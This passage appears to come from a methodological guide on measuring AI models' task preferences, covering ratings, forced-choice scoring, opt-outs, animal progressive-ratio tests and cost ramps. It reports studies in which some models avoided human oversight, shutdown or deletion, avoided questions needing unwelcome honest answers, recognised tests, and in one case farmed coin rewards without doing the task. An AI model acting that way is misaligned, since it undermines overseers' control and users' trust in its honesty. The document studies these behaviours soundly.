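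The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stated costs because Yamin and colleagues appear to have fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions they used to calculate the match. That could account for much of the small gap for Llama, but hardly for the 58-point gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A bigger problem is that they asked each model what the costs "should be" in a system it was helping to design. A doctor might believe that a missed illness should count for ten times as much as a false alarm without practising that way. Some of the mismatch may therefore reflect a difference between the models' principles and their decisions, rather than a failure to describe those decisions. It would be better to ask each model what trade-off its own diagnoses reflect.

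The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. Adding a probability of illness made the models more decisive, which raised the implied cost of deferral, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate.

### How much weight to give the answers

Direct questions produce data quickly. Hung collected 11,528 responses, most of them to questions about preferences, in 102 minutes. Direct questions can also cover options that an evaluator can't easily stage, such as the deletion of a model's weights. Some of the poor results may come from asking the wrong questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that much of the evidence against self-reports concerns broad personality traits, which are weak predictors of specific behaviour even in humans. They note that questions about the intention to do a specific thing predict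 human behaviour substantially better. "Which of these tasks will you start first?" is therefore a better question for the company's agent than "Are you conscientious?"

The main argument against self-reports is that the system may only be repeating what it learned in training about how AI assistants behave, or should behave. Blandfort and Pawar's results support this, but a generic answer can still be correct. In their evaluations, a given model's behaviour correlated at 0.53 with the average behaviour of other models, far higher than with any of its own predictions. Wang and colleagues likewise found that all 20 of their models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. A system that describes a typical assistant will therefore often describe itself fairly well. Its answers are least reliable where it differs from other systems, and those differences are what an evaluator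 most needs to find.

She can check for this by asking the same questions about "a capable AI assistant" and by putting them to a different model. If all the answers agree, they may still be a useful first guess, but they aren't evidence of anything particular to her system. Self-reports are most useful for deciding which options to test further, and as provisional evidence about options she can't test any other way.

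In the example, the evaluator asks the agent to rate each of the 120 tasks five times, each time in a new conversation. The mean ratings are 8.5 for debugging (D), 7.0 for metaphors (W) and 5.0 for sorting (S). She records a prediction that the agent will most often start with debugging. The prediction is the same for both versions of the queue because the rating question didn't mention the set-up steps. She can't tell whether 5.0 means that the agent is indifferent to sorting or that it avoids giving low marks. She also can't tell from the 1.5-point gap between debugging and metaphors how much extra work the agent would do to get one instead of the other.

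## Choice tests and how to score them

The agent rated debugging above metaphors, but it rated the tasks one at a time and never had to give one up to do the other. In a forced-choice test, the evaluator offers the agent two tasks, lets it do only one, and counts how often it picks each kind.

### Running the test

The evaluator in the example compares metaphors (W), debugging (D) and sorting (S) two at a time. For each comparison, she draws 25 pairs of tasks from her matched set, such as one particular function to debug and one particular list to sort. She shows each pair twice in each order, starting a new conversation every time, which gives her 100 trials per comparison. Her prompt is "Here are two tasks from the queue. Write A or B on the first line to show which one you will do, then do it."

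Showing each pair of tasks in both orders exposes position bias, and the repeats show how often the agent changes its pick when nothing else has changed. But the 100 trials aren't independent, because each pair of tasks appears in four of them, so she should resample pairs instead of single trials when she calculates margins of error.

For each trial, she records the order of the options, the letter the agent wrote and whether it then did the task it had picked. An agent might write "A" and do both tasks, or pick a long list and stop halfway. She counts these cases and refusals separately because they don't show a clear preference for one kind of work.

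### Turning choices into scores

Suppose the agent picks metaphors over debugging in 65 of 100 trials, metaphors over sorting in 90, and debugging over sorting in 80. The usual way to turn such counts into utility scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a single score, u, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one option beats the other:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = u(W) − u(D)

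Here P is the probability that the agent picks W over D. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero for an even split and moves further from zero as the choice becomes more lopsided.

With three options and equal numbers of trials, the evaluator can calculate the scores by hand. Each option's score is its average log-odds against all three options, counting zero against itself. For metaphors this is (0 + 0.619 + 2.197) / 3, or 0.94. Debugging scores 0.26 and sorting −1.19. She can then use the formula to predict win rates from these scores and compare them with the observed ones.

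| Pair | Observed wins in 100 | Log-odds | Wins predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| W over D | 65 | 0.619 | 66.4 |
| W over S | 90 | 2.197 | 89.4 |
| D over S | 80 | 1.386 | 81.0 |

The largest error is 1.4 wins, well within what chance would produce in 100 trials, so one score per kind of task describes these choices adequately. The check is lenient, though, because two adjustable gaps between scores have to fit only three win rates. A test with ten kinds of task would be stricter, because nine gaps would have to fit 45 win rates.

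Averaging fails if an option wins every trial, because its log-odds are infinite. Software instead finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, usually with a small penalty on extreme scores. Without the penalty, this method gives 0.92, 0.26 and −1.18 here, almost the same as the averages. Multiplying a score by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it to the Elo scale, on which metaphors lead debugging by 119 points and debugging leads sorting by 252. The Thurstone model uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one and usually gives very similar rankings.

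Researchers began fitting scores like these to language models on a large scale with *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. As Wang and colleagues describe it, models read descriptions of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and said which they preferred. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These were stated preferences, since choosing an outcome did not make it happen.

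### Position bias

Showing both orders stops position bias from favouring a particular option, but the bias still distorts the scores. Suppose metaphors won 40 of the 50 trials in which they came first and 25 of the 50 in which they came second. The total is still 65, but the agent clearly leans towards whatever it reads first. The evaluator can estimate this tendency by adding a position term, α, to the model:

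ln(P / (1 − P)) = u(first) − u(second) + α

P is now the probability that the agent picks the option in first place. With metaphors first, the log-odds are ln(40/10), or 1.39, which equals the gap plus α. With debugging first, the agent split evenly, so α minus the gap is zero. The gap and α are therefore both 0.69, which means the agent's bias towards the first option is as strong as its preference for metaphors. A gap of 0.69 corresponds to metaphors winning 67 times in 100, slightly more than the 65 she observed, because pooling the two orders moved the observed result towards an even split.

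A stronger bias can hide a preference completely. For Llama 3.3 70B, Wang and colleagues measured a bias of 964 Elo points on occupational tasks, which means odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. If the agent in the example were that biased, metaphors would win only about 50.3 times in 100 despite its preference for them, and no ordinary test could distinguish that from indifference.

The bias also differs between tests, so an evaluator can't reuse a correction from an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when choosing between questions (by 284 points) and towards the first when choosing between occupational tasks (by 196). Models that reasoned before answering had an average bias of about 100 points in both tests, while the others averaged 230 points on questions and 417 on occupational tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider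 both options more fully, but the reasoning models were also more capable on average, which may explain some of the difference.

A single position term is appropriate only if the bias is the same for every pair. The bias may vary if some task descriptions are much longer than others, and the researcher should then fit a separate term for each kind of pair.

### Cycles

Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. Suppose the agent picked metaphors over debugging 65 times in 100, debugging over sorting 80 times, and sorting over metaphors 60 times. These preferences form a cycle, so they are intransitive. Averaging the log-odds still produces three scores: 0.26 for debugging, 0.07 for metaphors and −0.33 for sorting. These scores imply that debugging beats metaphors 55 times in 100, but it won only 35. The scores themselves look normal, so finding the problem requires comparing the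 win rates they imply with the observed ones.

An agent with cyclic preferences has no overall favourite, so which task it picks depends on what else is available. It may also be exploitable. Suppose it will give up a little to swap sorting for debugging, debugging for metaphors, and metaphors for sorting. Someone can offer it these swaps in turn, and it will end up with the task it started with, having given something up each time. Wang and colleagues mention this risk, known as Dutch-booking, as a reason to care whether models have stable preferences.

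Cycles can also arise by chance. With one trial per pair, three options can produce eight patterns of wins, two of which are cycles, so an agent that picks at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. An agent that always takes the first option will do the same if the options are presented in random order. *Social Priors* checked 20 triples and found no cycles. This rules out random choice, but if the true rate were 14%, a sample of 20 triples would still contain no cycles about one time in 20.

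In Wang and colleagues' experiment with questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67 across the 20 models. Without the six models with the strongest position biases, it was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For occupational tasks, the correlation without strongly biased models was only −0.25, so much of the apparent gain in coherence on those tasks may come from weaker position bias. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. But the cause matters to an evaluator, because she can largely cancel position bias by balancing the order of the options and fitting α, but has no similar correction for a cycle that persists in both orders.

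More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning their fitted win rates were further from 50%, but they may only have been choosing less erratically.

### Whether the agent wants any of the options

The scores in the example average zero only by convention. Adding ten to each would leave every prediction unchanged, so sorting's score of −1.19 doesn't mean the agent would rather not sort.

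To find out whether it would, the evaluator adds an opt-out, such as leaving the task for a colleague, and scores it like any other option. Suppose the agent sorts the list in 40 trials out of 100 and leaves it in the other 60. The opt-out then scores 0.41 more than sorting. If she sets the opt-out to zero, metaphors score 1.73, debugging 1.05 and sorting −0.41. The gaps between the tasks haven't changed, but a negative score now means the agent declines the task more often than it accepts it. She should offer the opt-out against all three kinds of task, so that the zero point doesn't depend on one comparison.

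*Social Priors* shows why this matters when comparing systems. It trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that attributed different motives to people who use AI. It then offered each copy pairs from a set of 60 creative and tedious tasks, and the copy could choose either task or opt out. A task might be for the user, a third party, the model's own interest or nobody in particular. Each copy made 2,272 comparisons, seeing every pair in both orders. The scoring included terms for each task's position in the pair and its tedium.

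The original model scored helping the user 1.57 above helping a third party, which corresponds to choosing the user about 83% of the time. For copies trained on documents in which users mostly exploit others, the gap was 0.15, or about 54%. A test without an opt-out would also have shown the gap narrowing. It would not have shown that training on any of the four sets of documents, including one in which users mostly help others, lowered every beneficiary's score relative to opting out.

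The meaning of a zero score depends on the form of the opt-out. An agent may pass a list to a colleague more readily than it would end a conversation. Developers also train models to complete what users ask for, which probably makes them opt out less often. A positive score therefore shows only that the agent accepts the task more often than it takes that particular opt-out.

### From single tasks to bundles

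The company's agent usually has several jobs to do, so it would be convenient if the evaluator could add the scores of single tasks. This requires a zero point that isn't arbitrary. On the original scale, debugging scores 0.26, which would seem to make any bundle more attractive, but that number depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. With the opt-out set at zero, adding the scores gives a prediction that the evaluator can test. Adding a sorting task to a metaphor task should lower the total from 1.73 to 1.32, so the agent should prefer the metaphor task alone.

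In a small test of this kind, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between ten tasks, opting out, and writing whatever they liked. They chose first between single options and then between sequences of two. A sequence's score correlated clearly, but far from perfectly, with the sum of the scores of its two options. GPT-5 mini's scores for sequences of the tasks it liked least were higher than a linear relationship would predict, as if adding a second very unattractive task made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked many single tasks above opting out but ranked sequences of the same tasks below it.

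That result for Haiku suggests that a score from single tasks may overstate an agent's willingness to take on a full queue. The evidence is limited because neither model had to do the tasks it chose. The ten tasks were also split between five seriously harmful ones, such as engineering a lethal virus, and five harmless ones, so some of the correlation may reflect only the models' avoidance of harmful work. An evaluator predicting choices between bundles of routine tasks should test some of those bundles directly.

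### What 20 models chose

The most extensive study of choices with consequences is Wang and colleagues', which consists of three experiments.

The experiment on tedium had models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The researchers classed sorting words, converting temperatures and converting Roman numerals as tedious, and writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms as creative. Each model made 900 choices, which for most tasks ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160. Metaphors take more words than temperatures, so the researchers compared tasks at equal output length rather than equal numbers of items.

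More capable models had a stronger tendency to shorten tedious work more often than creative work. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. The models may have shortened the tedious work to avoid errors. They had to do the conversions without showing any working, and choosing 80 instead of 160 left fewer chances for a mistake. The experiment also never offered a choice between metaphors and sorting, so it doesn't show which task a model would choose.

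For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues took 180 real questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. They created the leisure questions by letting the models write about anything and having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that might have prompted each piece. Each model made 900 choices between questions in different categories. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored well below average for all 20 models.

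Leisure may have come first for reasons other than its topic. A language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest, and the tested models may have favoured the model-written style. The leisure questions also tended to call for abstract reflection, which is hard to get wrong.

Wang and colleagues next used a larger set of 514 questions to look for the features that made questions attractive. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a question's score is the sum of the effects of its features. The last column of the table converts four of these effects into how often a question with the feature would beat an otherwise identical one without it.

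| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Implied wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76 |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33 |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14 |
| Obscene wording | −463 | 7 |

Models also favoured well-written questions and questions from people who sounded distressed. The models labelled these features themselves and often disagreed, especially about how helpful an answer could be. The labels for obscenity were more consistent, but about 94% of them were "none", so the estimate for obscenity is based on few questions.

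Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome honesty covert sycophancy. They suggest that training has taught models to stop flattering users openly, but that models still avoid having to say something unflattering. That is plausible, but questions with unwelcome answers may differ from others in ways that the 15 labelled features don't cover. The finding also doesn't show how honestly a model answers, because it concerns only which question the model chooses to answer. The company's agent might leave the applicant with the doomed business plan until last and still tell him the truth.

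The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of occupational tasks. Models chose between 180 tasks from nine sectors. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate ranked lowest, while retail and finance also scored below average. Models' rankings were less similar for sectors than for categories of question, with a median correlation between two models of 0.53 compared with 0.79.

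Wang and colleagues compared the first question in each category only with the first questions in the other categories, the second only with the second, and so on. No chain of choices connects these groups of questions, so only the penalty on extreme scores puts them on a common scale. This makes score comparisons between questions in different groups unreliable, but it has little effect on the averages for categories and sectors.

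The models also had free time with no list of options to choose from. When asked to write whatever they liked, they produced 400 essays, 84% of which were contemplative. When they had a command line and web access instead, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A forced choice can only rank the options on offer, so it could easily miss what an agent would do if left alone with its tools.

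### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic includes choice tests in some of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4 chose between two tasks and completed the one it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type of work and likely impact (positive, neutral or negative). Some gave the model a free choice, such as "Do anything you like", and some were opt-outs, such as "Do nothing". Anthropic calculated Elo ratings for the tasks over 75 rounds of comparisons and set the average rating of the opt-outs to zero.

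Harm was by far the strongest predictor. Opus 4 rated 87.2% of harmful tasks below opting out, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. It also favoured free choices over specific instructions and had a weak preference for easier tasks. The card doesn't give the number of tasks in the pool, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

Anthropic found no consistent preference for any topic or type of work, whereas Wang and colleagues found strong preferences between kinds of question. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The tasks offered to Opus 4 included requests to synthesise opioids and sabotage nuclear plants, and choosing to write a poem over helping to sabotage a nuclear plant doesn't show whether the model prefers poems to engineering. Anthropic's conclusion that most real use suits the model's preferences also depends on its invented tasks resembling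 what users ask for, and on few users making harmful requests.

Anthropic kept the test in later system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports task preferences alongside interviews, readings of the model's internal activity and outside assessments. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards from Claude 4 to Mythos cover only five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

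Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, showed no aversion to tasks presented in a cold or contemptuous manner. It was also more willing to trade helpfulness for changes meant to improve its welfare, although that finding concerns what the model will give up. A test that worked for an earlier model may therefore need new predictors for its successor, and an evaluator should repeat the test whenever the model behind her agent changes.

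### Whether picking a task and doing it is enough

Wang and colleagues count their models' choices as revealed preferences because each model has to do what it picks. *Alignment Revisited* used hypothetical scenarios. In one prompt, it asks the model whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the next, it tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks whether he likes Veronica, who earns more, or Flora, who is more attractive.

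Across all topics, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and specific cases. But believing that most people put looks first is consistent with believing that Peter wouldn't.

Requiring the model to do the task it chooses improves the test, but it may make less difference than it seems, because the model writes its letter before it does any work. At that point, the test differs from a hypothetical question only in its instruction to do the task afterwards. In the GDPval experiment, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) without warning the models. They reasonably point out that the models still had to choose as if they would do the whole job. But the choice then depended on what the models expected, and nobody knows how much the work a model expects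 to do affects its choice. *Social Priors* relies on the same expectation, because it reads the choice from the probabilities of the letters A and B before the model has done any of the task.

The evaluator can check whether expecting to do the work affects the agent's choices by running the same pairs again with the instruction "Say which task you would do. You will not have to do either." If the choices stay the same, having to do the work added nothing to the measurement. If they change, the version with real work is the better guide to the queue. None of Wang and colleagues' three experiments includes this comparison.

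Models may also recognise the test and choose whatever the tester seems to want. Wang and colleagues consider this a smaller problem here than in most evaluations, because most of their choices have no obviously right answer. That argument is convincing for crossword clues and metaphors, but less so for harmful tasks, where it is easy to guess which choice looks better. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

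For the company's agent, the more important difference is between choosing one task and choosing the order of several. In the test, if the agent picks metaphors, the debugging doesn't get done. In the queue, it will normally get to everything, so it may start with a task it wouldn't have picked if it could do only one. The evaluator can't rule this out until she compares her predictions with the reserved queues.

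She can still turn the scores into a prediction if she assumes that a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two. She raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives metaphors a 62% chance of coming first, debugging 31% and sorting 7%. The 31-point lead is well above her 15-point limit for a tie, so she records a prediction that the agent will most often start with metaphors, whereas the ratings had favoured debugging. She makes the same prediction for both versions of the queue, because none of the tasks in the choice test required set-up steps.

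## Measuring how much cost a system will bear

The agent in the example picked metaphors over debugging in 65 of 100 trials, but it never had to do anything extra to get either. The trials therefore can't show how much work it would do for either, which may matter in the version of the queue with 20 set-up steps. To find out, the evaluator has to require extra work for each kind of task and increase the amount until the agent stops doing it. Psychologists have long run tests like this with animals.

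### The progressive ratio schedule

On a progressive ratio schedule, each further reward costs more work than the last. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, ran such a test with 24 rats, which touched a white square on a screen to earn food pellets. The rats first learned to touch it once per pellet, then five times. After that, the requirement rose with every pellet. For half of the rats, the researchers used this formula for the nth requirement, rounded to the nearest whole number:

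requirement = 5e^(0.2n) − 5

This gives response requirements of 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25, 32, 40, 50 and so on. A rat that has just completed the requirement of 40 has made a total of 166 responses for 11 pellets.

The test also needs a rule for when an animal has given up. Hailwood and colleagues ended a session when a rat had gone 180 seconds without touching the screen, or after 45 minutes. The breakpoint was the last requirement completed, so a rat that earned its pellet at 40 but gave up before reaching 50 had a breakpoint of 40.

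The researchers changed the value of the reward to check that the breakpoint depended on it. Breakpoints rose when each completed requirement earned three pellets instead of one, and fell when the rats had an hour of free access to food beforehand. The other half of the rats worked on a schedule that rose by four responses each time (1, 5, 9, 13), and their average breakpoint was almost the same.

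### What a breakpoint misses

Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015) report in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule* that other experiments have found the breakpoint does depend on the size of the steps. They also point out that the breakpoint is variable because it is based on a single moment and ignores the rest of the session. They add that researchers disagree about how long an animal must pause before it counts as having stopped. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues waited five minutes, while Hailwood and colleagues waited three.

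Limits on session length can also make recorded breakpoints too low. In Hailwood and colleagues' experiment, 7 of the 24 rats were still working after 45 minutes when the reward was one pellet, and 14 were still working when it was three. Those rats' recorded breakpoints are only lower bounds, so the experiment probably understated the effect of the larger reward.

Since a rat may also stop because it is tired or sedated, Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues used a model that separates ability from value. It describes how fast a rat responds at each stage of the session, once it has started on a requirement:

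R = 1 / [δ(1 + T/a)]

R is the response rate, and T is the time the previous reward took to earn, including the pause before the rat started. δ is the shortest time in which the rat can make a response, so it reflects physical ability. The parameter a is how long one reward keeps the rat active, and the researchers treat it as the measure of value. Their rats worked for either sugar solution or corn oil, and the breakpoints for the two didn't differ significantly. But when the rats were hungry, a was higher for corn oil. An evaluator can't apply this model to an AI agent, because an agent's speed depends largely on the hardware it runs on. She can still record more than the stopping point, such as errors and pauses.

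The breakpoint also depends on what else is available. Salamone and colleagues describe rats that pressed a lever on a progressive ratio schedule for pellets they liked. When the researchers added free laboratory chow, which the rats liked less, the rats pressed far less often, even though the pellets had not changed. Similarly, rats on dopamine-blocking drugs often avoided climbing a barrier for four pellets if they could get two without climbing, but climbed it if the alternative was nothing. A breakpoint therefore measures what a reward is worth relative to the alternative, and an evaluator who compares several rewards should keep the alternative the same.

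### Demand curves

A demand curve shows how much of a reward a subject takes at each price, so it uses the whole range of prices instead of only the last one paid. Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg proposed a widely used equation for it in 2008:

log₁₀ Q = log₁₀ Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

The terms have the following meanings:

- Q is the amount of the reward that the subject takes.
- C is the price, such as the number of lever presses per pellet.
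- Q₀ is the amount the subject would take if the reward were free.
- k is the range over which consumption can fall, in powers of ten. If k is 2, consumption can fall to a hundredth of Q₀.
- α determines how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. A smaller α means the subject keeps paying for longer.

Suppose a rat would take 20 pellets if they required no presses, and k is 2. If α is 0.001, the rat takes about 8.7 pellets when each requires ten presses and 1.6 when each requires 40. If α is 0.0005, it takes about 12.9 and 4.4 pellets, respectively. With the larger α, the rat's total number of presses rises until each pellet requires about 14 presses. Beyond that, the total falls because the number of pellets taken drops by a larger proportion than the presses per pellet rise. With the smaller α, the total peaks at about 29 presses per pellet.

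Q₀ appears in the exponent so that researchers can compare α between rewards that animals take in different amounts, such as pellets and sips of liquid. They have to use the same k for both rewards, because changing k also changes the fitted α. The equation can't be fitted to data from prices at which the subject takes nothing, because zero has no logarithm.

That is a serious limitation for a language model, which often takes an option at one price and never takes it at a higher one. Its demand curve usually shows the probability that it accepts at each price, and a logistic curve fits this better because it runs from near one to near zero. Testing several prices is worthwhile with either kind of curve, because the curves for two rewards can cross.

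### Cost ramps

A cost ramp applies the same idea to prompts. The evaluator raises the stated cost of an option from one prompt to the next and looks for the switch point, the cost at which the model stops choosing that option. Each prompt normally starts a new conversation, so the model doesn't build up a history of work as a rat does.

The ramps in current use derive from Keeling and colleagues' game, in which models weighed points against pain. They also tested a version in which choosing 2 instead of the higher-scoring 3 brought a stated amount of pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, which had avoided pain at every level, tended to keep the points however great the pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure, while GPT-4o sometimes gave them up for either reason. A model's switch point for one kind of consequence therefore does not reliably predict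 its response to another.

Models might also have been reacting to the words "pain" and "pleasure" themselves. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced the pain with consequences that could apply to an AI system. Five versions each attached a different consequence to choosing 3: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a risk of deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The level ranged from 0 (no consequence) to 10, and the researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each level. With eight models and six consequences, they had 48 combinations to classify.

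For each combination, they fitted a logistic curve to the probability P of taking the three points:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × level

The switch point is the level at which P is one half, or −β₀/β₁. GPT-4o's switch point for the risk of deletion was 3.9. The formula produces a number even if the model never switches. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a switch point of 68.8 for oversight, on a scale that ended at 10. An evaluator should therefore look at the model's choices before using the fitted value.

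Mikaelson and colleagues sorted the combinations into four patterns.

| Pattern | What it required | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A large, smooth change with no reversals | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold | At least a medium-sized change with no reversals, usually abrupt | 4 (8.3%) |
| Weak | A significant change that failed the requirements above | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | No significant change, or a very small one | 26 (54.2%) |

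They regard the first two patterns as coherent, which covers five of the 48 combinations, or 10.4%. This figure probably understates how often the models responded to the costs, because a model's choices counted as coherent only if they never reversed direction over the 11 levels. With 50 runs per level, a model could fail by taking the points 30 times at one level and 31 times at the next, which could easily happen by chance. In five of the 17 "weak" combinations, including GPT-4o's response to deletion, the model always made the same choice at one level and never made it at another. Some of the others may have been erratic, but the label doesn't distinguish them from clear responses with a little noise.

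A coherent pattern can also mean different things. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when the risk of deletion was zero and refused them at every higher level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the stated risk reached 50%. Both patterns count as thresholds, but only Sonnet 4.5's shows sensitivity to the size of the risk. Opus 4.1 may have been reacting to any mention of a nonzero risk of deletion.

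The only adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. But the prompt for that test, as printed in the paper's appendix, describes 0 as "no shutdown time" and 10 as the longest imaginable shutdown, so it is unclear whether Gemini was responding to restricted capabilities or to shutdown.

The models may have avoided some costs only because those costs would stop them from earning points in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switch point falling from 7.3 to 3.8. Both results are evidence against this explanation. The researchers treat GPT-5's result as partial support for it, because the model's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant. However, GPT-5's slope changed only from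 −0.20 to −0.16, and the result may have lost significance because the final-round test had ten runs per level instead of 50.

As in Keeling and colleagues' game, the choices were stated preferences and the prompts set the goal of maximising points, so a model that ignored every consequence may have been following instructions. Two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed no trade-off in any test and accounted for 12 of the 26 combinations without one.

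### Costs in a virtual environment

Tagliabue and Dung put a price on reading letters, which the agent could actually do. Each of the four rooms in their virtual environment held 20 letters on one theme:

- **Theme A:** topics the model had said it would like to discuss, such as consciousness
- **Theme B:** coding problems
- **Theme C:** repetitive requests, such as making lists
- **Theme D:** criticism and belittling remarks

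The experiment used Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ten sessions per model in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent could move and read freely. In the second, it had 200 coins to spend and learned after four letters that entering a room now cost 20 coins for theme A, ten for B or C, and two for D. In the third, entering a room earned two coins for theme A, ten for B or C, and 20 for the criticism in D. The table shows the average share of letters that came from theme A. An agent with no preference would read about 25% from each theme.

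| Model | No coins | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When reading was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favoured the topics they had named earlier, which is reasonable evidence that their answers were related to their behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such preference. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference at first but lost nearly all of it when the fees began. Opus 4 kept more of its preference. In the individual session data, it still read an average of 6.0 theme A letters per session with fees, compared with 4.4 from theme D.

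Tagliabue and Dung take this as a sign that Opus 4 kept its preferences under economic pressure, but the pressure was weak. The agent paid only to enter a room, so for 20 coins it could have read every letter in room A. The coins also had no other use, and the researchers gave the agent no reason to save them. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins.

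The timing of the fees also weakens the evidence. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each began with theme A in about eight of ten sessions in this condition, but they made that choice before they knew about the fees. The shares in the table also include the first four letters, which were free to read. Announcing the fees may itself have changed how the agents explored, since Opus 4 read more letters per session with fees than without them (16.6 compared with 10.7).

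The rewards had a larger effect. Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 on its preferred topics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that it could collect coins by repeatedly entering and leaving the critical room without reading anything, and earned an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Opus 4 did this in a few sessions. In another session, it wrote that it should resist collecting coins, then stopped in the hallway and read nothing more. The models may have treated the coins as a score they were supposed to maximise, so these results don't establish that they valued coins more than interesting letters.

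The agents' reasons for stopping complicate the results further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually stopped exploring after five to seven minutes because it mistakenly treated every letter as answered. Sonnet 4 sometimes made the same mistake. Opus 4 often paused to write reflections and then carried on. Under the stopping rules used for rats, the mistaken stops and possibly the pauses would have counted as giving up.

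Even with a better currency, this experiment couldn't have produced a breakpoint, because each room had only one fee. An evaluator would have to vary the fee for the same room to find the fee at which the agent stopped entering it.

Tagliabue and Dung still consider the rooms more promising than their other experiment, a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing. Scores could range from 42 to 294, and trivial changes to the prompt changed them substantially. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt asked it to put its answer in a code block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to assess an unrelated dialogue.

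### Trading helpfulness for welfare

Researchers can also test how much helpfulness a model will give up. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 was more willing than earlier models to trade helpfulness for changes meant to improve its welfare. This is a more meaningful sacrifice than giving up coins with no use, because developers train models to be helpful.

But this also makes the models harder to compare. If one model gives up more helpfulness than another for the same change, it may value the change more, or it may value helpfulness less. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by testing how much helpfulness each model gives up for something unrelated to welfare. If Sonnet 5 also gave up more for that, it would probably be because it values helpfulness less.

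A model that agrees to be "slightly less helpful" in a hypothetical trade may not give a real user a worse answer. To measure a revealed preference, the evaluator would have to let the model give the worse answer and then make the change the model chose in return.

### A breakpoint test for an agent

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a progressive ratio test of a language model. The money-sending experiment in *Value Leakage* comes close, but its tool always failed, so the models never received what they were working for. How many times they tried could also have depended on how long they expected the fault to last.

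The evaluator in the example can build a closer equivalent of the animal test. The work is converting units, and the reward is access to a task from her matched set. Unit conversion is the kind of tedious work that Wang and colleagues' models tended to shorten. Each session has five steps:

1. She starts a new conversation and tells the agent which kind of task it can earn. The kind stays the same throughout the session.
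2. The software shows the agent one conversion, such as 14 miles into kilometres, and waits for the answer before showing the next. Only correct answers count.
3. When the agent has done the required number, it receives a new task of the promised kind and does it. The requirement then rises through the same sequence as for the rats.
4. The agent can end the session at any time with a "stop" command. Otherwise, the session ends after the requirement of 95, by which point the agent has done 450 conversions.
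5. She records the last requirement the agent completed and why the session ended.

Her prompt reads: "You can earn a debugging task by converting units. The price will rise each time. You may stop whenever you like, and nobody needs the conversions." Stopping leads to the same outcome in every session, so a difference between two breakpoints can't come from a difference in what happens after the system stops.

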